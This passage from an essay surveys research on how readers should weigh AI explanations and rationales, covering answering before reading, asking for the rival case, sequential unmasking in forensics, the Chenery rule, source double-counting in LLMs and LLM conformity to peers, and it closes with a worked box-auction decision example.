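Fok and Weld reviewed 29 comparisons from published experiments. In all five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results were published. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarizes five separate studies with 731 participants,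 in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers only when checking took less effort than solving the task.

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) measured how much effort checking takes. They asked 80 people to judge claims that other people had written to fool readers. Some participants saw an explanation from ChatGPT, some saw the ten Wikipedia passages that ChatGPT had used, and some saw both. Another group saw a case for the claim and a case against it. ChatGPT's verdicts were right for 78% of the claims.

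| Shown with the claim | Readers' accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Readers' accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Cases for and against | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people who read the passages did about as well as those who read the explanation (73% and 74%), but they took two and a half minutes per claim instead of one. They also made different mistakes, and ChatGPT's errors misled them much less. On these figures, the passages would give better results than the explanation if the model were right less than about 70% of the time.

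Reading the explanation along with the passages took slightly longer than reading the passages alone. It also seemed to bring back some of the errors, though with 16 people in each group, the drop from 54% to 43% could be chance. Readers who plan to check the sources may do better to read them before the explanation, or instead of it.

It can be safer for an AI to highlight the evidence for its suggestion than to write out its reasoning. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, written reasoning from an AI made people follow its wrong suggestions more often. Highlighting the relevant words in the text had no detectable effect on how often people followed wrong suggestions.

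### Answering before reading

Readers can also keep their own evidence separate by writing down an answer before looking at anyone else's. Suppose the bidder is right 70% of the time after inspecting the boxes, the appraiser is right 75% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. If both name box B, the chance that it is the right box is 87.5%. If the bidder names box A and the appraiser names box B, the chance that box B is right is 56%. A bidder who reads the page first can't make this calculation, because nobody knows which box the bidder would have chosen without reading it.

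In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several *cognitive forcing functions*, designs that interrupt automatic acceptance, for example by making people commit to a judgment before they see the AI's. These designs reduced reliance on wrong recommendations more than explanations did, but people liked them less. The designs also mainly helped participants who enjoy effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome.

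Results since then are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three such designs failed to reduce the influence of biased recommendations. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people decided whether two pictures showed the same person and, in one condition, saw the AI's verdict only if it contradicted theirs. They kept their answer in 84% of the disagreements where it was correct and 41% of those where it was wrong. Overall, they did not perform significantly better or worse than people who saw the advice in other ways.

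The main danger of answering first is that readers may defend their own answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to switch to the AI's, even after allowing for which answer was correct. The trivia teams in Gor and colleagues' study also answered before seeing their two AI teammates' suggestions. They gave up a correct answer for a wrong one only 1.7% of the time. But when a team's first answer was wrong and one AI agreed with it, the team failed to adopt the other AI's correct answer 64.5% of the time. The agreeing AI deserved some weight because it may have been a separate source, but the teams gave it too much.

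The adviser needs to answer independently too. *From Tool to Teammate* was a randomized trial in which 70 clinicians worked through diagnostic cases with an AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 3% of the time when the AI gave its opinion first, and 48% of the time when it went second. When the AI goes second, a clinician who treats its agreement as a second opinion may be counting their own opinion twice.

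The psychologist Michael Bernstein told AJMC (2026), a journal on managed care, that having radiologists read images once without AI and again with it would take longer but would probably reduce their legal liability. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports similar advice from researchers, who also want radiologists to write down their first impression before they see the AI's output.

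### Asking for the rival's best case

A persuasive page for box B seems like evidence partly because the reader assumes that nobody could write one as good for box A. The reader can test that assumption by asking for a page that argues for box A. The swap test uses such pairs to study a writer over many cases, but here the reader needs only one pair, for one decision. If both pages are equally convincing and the reader can't check either, neither should change the estimate.

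In the experiment by Si and colleagues, seeing both cases raised accuracy from 35% to 56% when ChatGPT's one-sided explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when that explanation was right. These figures imply that asking for both cases is worthwhile only if the model is right less than 60% of the time, unless accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. ChatGPT was right more often than that, so one-sided explanations gave better overall accuracy. A reader therefore needs some idea of how often the answerer is right to decide whether to ask for the other side.

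The drawback arises because a model can invent support for a false claim. For example, one claim said that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for wins. ChatGPT's case against the claim correctly put him fifth, but its case for the claim stated just as plainly that he was third. In about 42% of the judgments that Si and colleagues analyzed, readers chose the side that seemed stronger. In another 27%, both cases supported the same answer, and readers adopted it. Sometimes this was because ChatGPT had refused to argue the side it was given, which revealed the answer it favored, as refusals do in a swap test.

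Later experiments also suggest that the remedy is partial. Showing both sides may have helped people with exam answers they could not check, as described earlier, and debates helped most when judges could verify quotations. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) likewise predicts that cases for and against will reduce excessive reliance without eliminating it. A second opinion from a different source may work better than a second argument from the same writer, because it can add evidence. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) cites a study in which second opinions from peers or another AI reduced reliance on wrong recommendations in some situations.

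### Recording the evidence before anyone has an answer

These habits apply to rationales that already exist. An organization that produces rationales can go further by having people record what they observe before they know which answer it will support. The record then can't be based on the answer, so it may contain information the answer leaves out, including evidence against it.

Forensic laboratories have a procedure for this called *linear sequential unmasking*. An examiner studies the trace from the crime before seeing the suspect's sample. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* gives the example of a handwriting expert who studies the letter forms in the disputed document before looking at the suspect's handwriting. An expanded version covers all kinds of information and puts the most objective, most relevant and least biasing material first. Under this version, a pathologist would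 examine the body before reading what witnesses said.

In 2004, the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The Justice Department's inspector general found that the examiners had reasoned in a circle, using features of Mayfield's print to interpret unclear marks in the Madrid print. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI laboratory adopted a more linear approach at least partly because of this finding.

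*The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review by Cooper and Meterko that found 29 studies showing confirmation bias across 14 forensic disciplines. But those studies don't measure how many errors sequential unmasking prevents. The procedure also takes staff and time, because someone has to hold back the suspect's sample and release it at the right moment.

Asking a language model for its reasons first is a much weaker version of this, because the model sees the whole question at once, but it can still change the answer considerably. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) had three models play survey respondents and say whether they supported affordable housing at different distances from their homes. Each model answered with a choice alone, a choice followed by a reason, and a reason followed by a choice. The table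 shows how often the choice given with a reason, in each order, differed from the choice alone, with 360 comparisons per cell.

| Model | Choice, then reason | Reason, then choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Phi-4 14B | 20.6% | 29.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.4% | 35.3% |

The first column shows roughly how often answers change for other reasons, such as random variation between runs. Phi-4's answers were already unstable, so the order accounts for only part of its 29.7%. For Qwen and Gemma the order clearly mattered, and both became less supportive of the housing on average. All three models also mentioned distance more often when they gave reasons first.

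The experiment shows that asking for the reasons first can change both the answer and the explanation. It can't show which order gives better answers, because these are opinions. Someone who wants to know why a model made a direct choice can't ask for the reasons first and assume they explain that choice.

### The Chenery rule

Under a related rule, American courts uphold a government agency's order only on grounds the agency relied on when it made the order. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), managers of a utility company had bought its preferred stock during a reorganization. The Securities and Exchange Commission refused to let them exchange those shares on the same terms as other shareholders, saying that principles from earlier court decisions required this. The Supreme Court disagreed about those decisions. The commission's lawyers also defended the order on other grounds, including the commission's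 experience with such purchases. The Court would not uphold the order on grounds the commission had not relied on, and sent the case back.

The Court has applied the rule many times since. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), it rejected statements officials had prepared for the lawsuit to justify building a highway through a park in Memphis. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), it declined to consider new reasons the department gave nine months after deciding to end a program for immigrants who had arrived as children. An agency may explain its original reasons more fully, but to rely on new ones it must make a new decision.

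Under the rule, a court judges a decision by the reasons the agency relied on, so even a correct decision can fail. After losing in 1943, the commission reached the same result again, this time citing its own experience and the purposes of the law, and the Court upheld it in 1947. The commission had already announced that result once and may have wanted to keep it, so the rule does not prevent an agency from writing reasons to fit an answer. It does make the agency itself responsible for the reasons, though sometimes the agency has to make the same decision twice.

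### Counting each source once

A reader with several reports can trace each one to its source and count each source once, which avoids assuming that the reports are independent. This gives the right result for copies, including rationales that different writers composed from the same answer. But if two reports from one source each contain some evidence of their own, counting the source once discards some of that evidence.

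Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, measured how much this matters. They gave language models made-up problems with a hidden yes-or-no fact. Two sources each issued three reports, each with a 65% chance of being right. The researchers varied the correlation between a source's errors from 0 (independent reports) to 1 (copies). They told the models all the relevant probabilities and which reports shared a source, so a short program could calculate the correct estimate for each problem.

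In one condition, the models were also told to use only the earliest report from each source. The score, which Shao and colleagues call *mismatch*, was the average squared difference between the model's probability and the correct one. The next table shows the results for a reader who follows each rule perfectly, and how the instruction changed the mismatch of Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from Anthropic.

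| Correlation within a source | Independent reports that three agreeing ones are worth | Mismatch from counting each source once | Mismatch from counting every report | Change for Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.045 | 0 | +0.030 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 0.024 | 0.009 | +0.007 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 0.012 | 0.021 | −0.010 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.030 | −0.030 |

Haiku tended to give agreeing reports too much weight. The instruction therefore helped when the reports were copies or near-copies, and hurt when they were mostly independent.

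Without the instruction, two larger models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, nearly always gave estimates within a tenth of a percentage point of the right one. When given the instruction, they followed it exactly in all 744 problems with independent errors, and their mismatch rose by about 0.044, which corresponds to a typical error of 21 percentage points. The instruction made no difference with exact copies, because the models already counted those correctly.

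A fourth model, GPT-6 Luna, usually stayed too close to the starting probability and ignored much of the evidence. On the problems with independent errors, it followed the instruction in only 165 of 744 cases, yet its mismatch fell by 0.014. How often a model follows the instruction is therefore a bad measure of whether the instruction works. Shao and colleagues recommend giving a model questions with known answers, with and without the instruction, and comparing the squared errors of its probabilities.

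A less drastic rule, taking the majority view of each source instead of its earliest report, would cut the loss on independent reports from 0.045 to 0.019. Shao and colleagues also tried a milder note telling the model that copies add nothing, that separate reports from one source may add something, and that it should avoid counting too much or too little. This note did almost no harm to any of the four models, but when the reports were copies, it helped Haiku much less than the strict instruction did.

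In practice, readers rarely know how strongly the errors are correlated. In a follow-up test, the researchers described the correlation only in words and withheld some of the other numbers. Opus then came within a tenth of a percentage point of the exact answer in 319 of 998 problems, and Sol in 435. Both had done so in all 998 when they had the numbers. A reader in this position should at least separate reports by people who looked at the evidence from reports by people who only heard the answer. Three appraisers from one firm may have made three separate inspections, so working for the same firm is a poor reason to discard two of their reports.

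### Resisting other agents

Developers have also tried telling models to stand firm against their peers. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, tested whether this makes models more discerning or only more stubborn. They asked 23 open models questions from three collections. Each model answered alone and then again after reading that its peers all gave a different answer. The researchers scripted the peers' answers, so they could make them right or wrong.

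A unanimous wrong group overturned 22.8% of correct answers on a broad knowledge test, 54.8% on difficult science questions and 71.0% on factual questions without answer options. Hussain and Nielbo define a model's *resistance* as the share of its correct answers that it keeps, and its *receptivity* as the share of its wrong answers that it replaces with the peers' correct ones.

Five methods that asked for an immediate answer all improved either resistance or receptivity and worsened the other. The strongest, which told models to reflect before answering, raised resistance on the broad test by 7.9 percentage points and lowered receptivity by 15.3. It would improve accuracy only where the model is right and its peers are wrong nearly twice as often as the reverse. Hussain and Nielbo wrote another of the five to avoid this tradeoff. It told models to decide on the merits and change their answer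 only for a reason they could name, but it still raised resistance by 4.9 points and lowered receptivity by 10.7.

The exception was having models work through the question step by step before committing to an answer. In subjects such as mathematics and physics, where a model can often derive the answer, this raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. It made no clear difference in subjects that depend on recall. On the difficult science questions, which these models usually got wrong, it raised resistance but lowered receptivity, as the other methods did. The researchers divided the subjects after noticing the pattern, which weakens the result somewhat, but someone given only the criterion grouped 56 of the 57 subjects the same way.

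A working calculation gives the model evidence that doesn't come from its peers. The model gets no such evidence from an instruction to be firm, so the instruction can't help it tell good peers from bad ones. The same applies to adding an artificial dissenter. One correct dissenter in an otherwise wrong group reduced conformity by 7.5 points on the broad test, but a dissenter who gave another wrong answer made no clear difference.

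### A worked decision

Suppose a bidder receives the answer "box B" with a fluent page arguing for it and doesn't know who wrote the page or what the writer had seen. Answers that came with such pages have been right 75% of the time. As before, a diamond is worth $100 and the seller asks $80 for the box. A 75% chance of a diamond is worth $75, so the bidder would not buy the box.

The page says that box B is heavier than an empty box should be. Among named boxes whose pages made this claim, the claim has been true of 90% of those with a diamond and 30% of the empty ones. The auction house will weigh the box for a fee. The results over 400 such auctions would be as follows.

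| Result of weighing | Named box holds the diamond | Named box is empty | Share with the diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavier, as the page says | 270 | 30 | 90% |
| No heavier | 30 | 70 | 30% |

The bidder should pay a $1 fee to weigh the box, because weighing is worth $7.50 per auction before the fee. Weighing confirms the claim three times in four, and the box is then worth $90 on average, $10 more than the price. Only then does the bidder become 90% confident in the claim, as someone who counts the page as a second report would be without weighing. If weighing doesn't confirm the claim, the bidder's confidence drops to 30%.

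If weighing costs $10, the bidder should skip it, stay at 75% and decline to buy. An unchecked claim about weight adds nothing to a record that already includes pages like this one, even though the page sounds as convincing as before. If the seller asked only $20 for the box, the bidder should buy without weighing, even if weighing cost only $1, because a box with a 30% chance of holding the diamond would still be a bargain.

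Now suppose that weighing is too expensive, but three agents name box B and each gives different reasons. Each has been right 75% of the time. If they inspected the boxes separately and their errors are unrelated, the chance that box B holds the diamond is 96.4%. If two of them copied the first agent's answer, it is still 75%. The bidder initially thought these two cases equally likely. The agents always agree if two of them copied, but only 44% of the time if they worked separately, so the bidder should now put the chance of copying at 70%. The overall chance that box B holds the diamond is then 81.5%.

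Buying at $80 would then gain about $1.50 on average. But if the bidder could first find out whether the agents had copied, and bought only if they hadn't, the average gain would be $5. The bidder could therefore pay up to about $3.50 to learn what each agent examined, for example from the auction house's list of visitors, and still come out no worse. If the list shows that only one of them ever saw the boxes, the bidder returns to the 75% estimate and doesn't buy.
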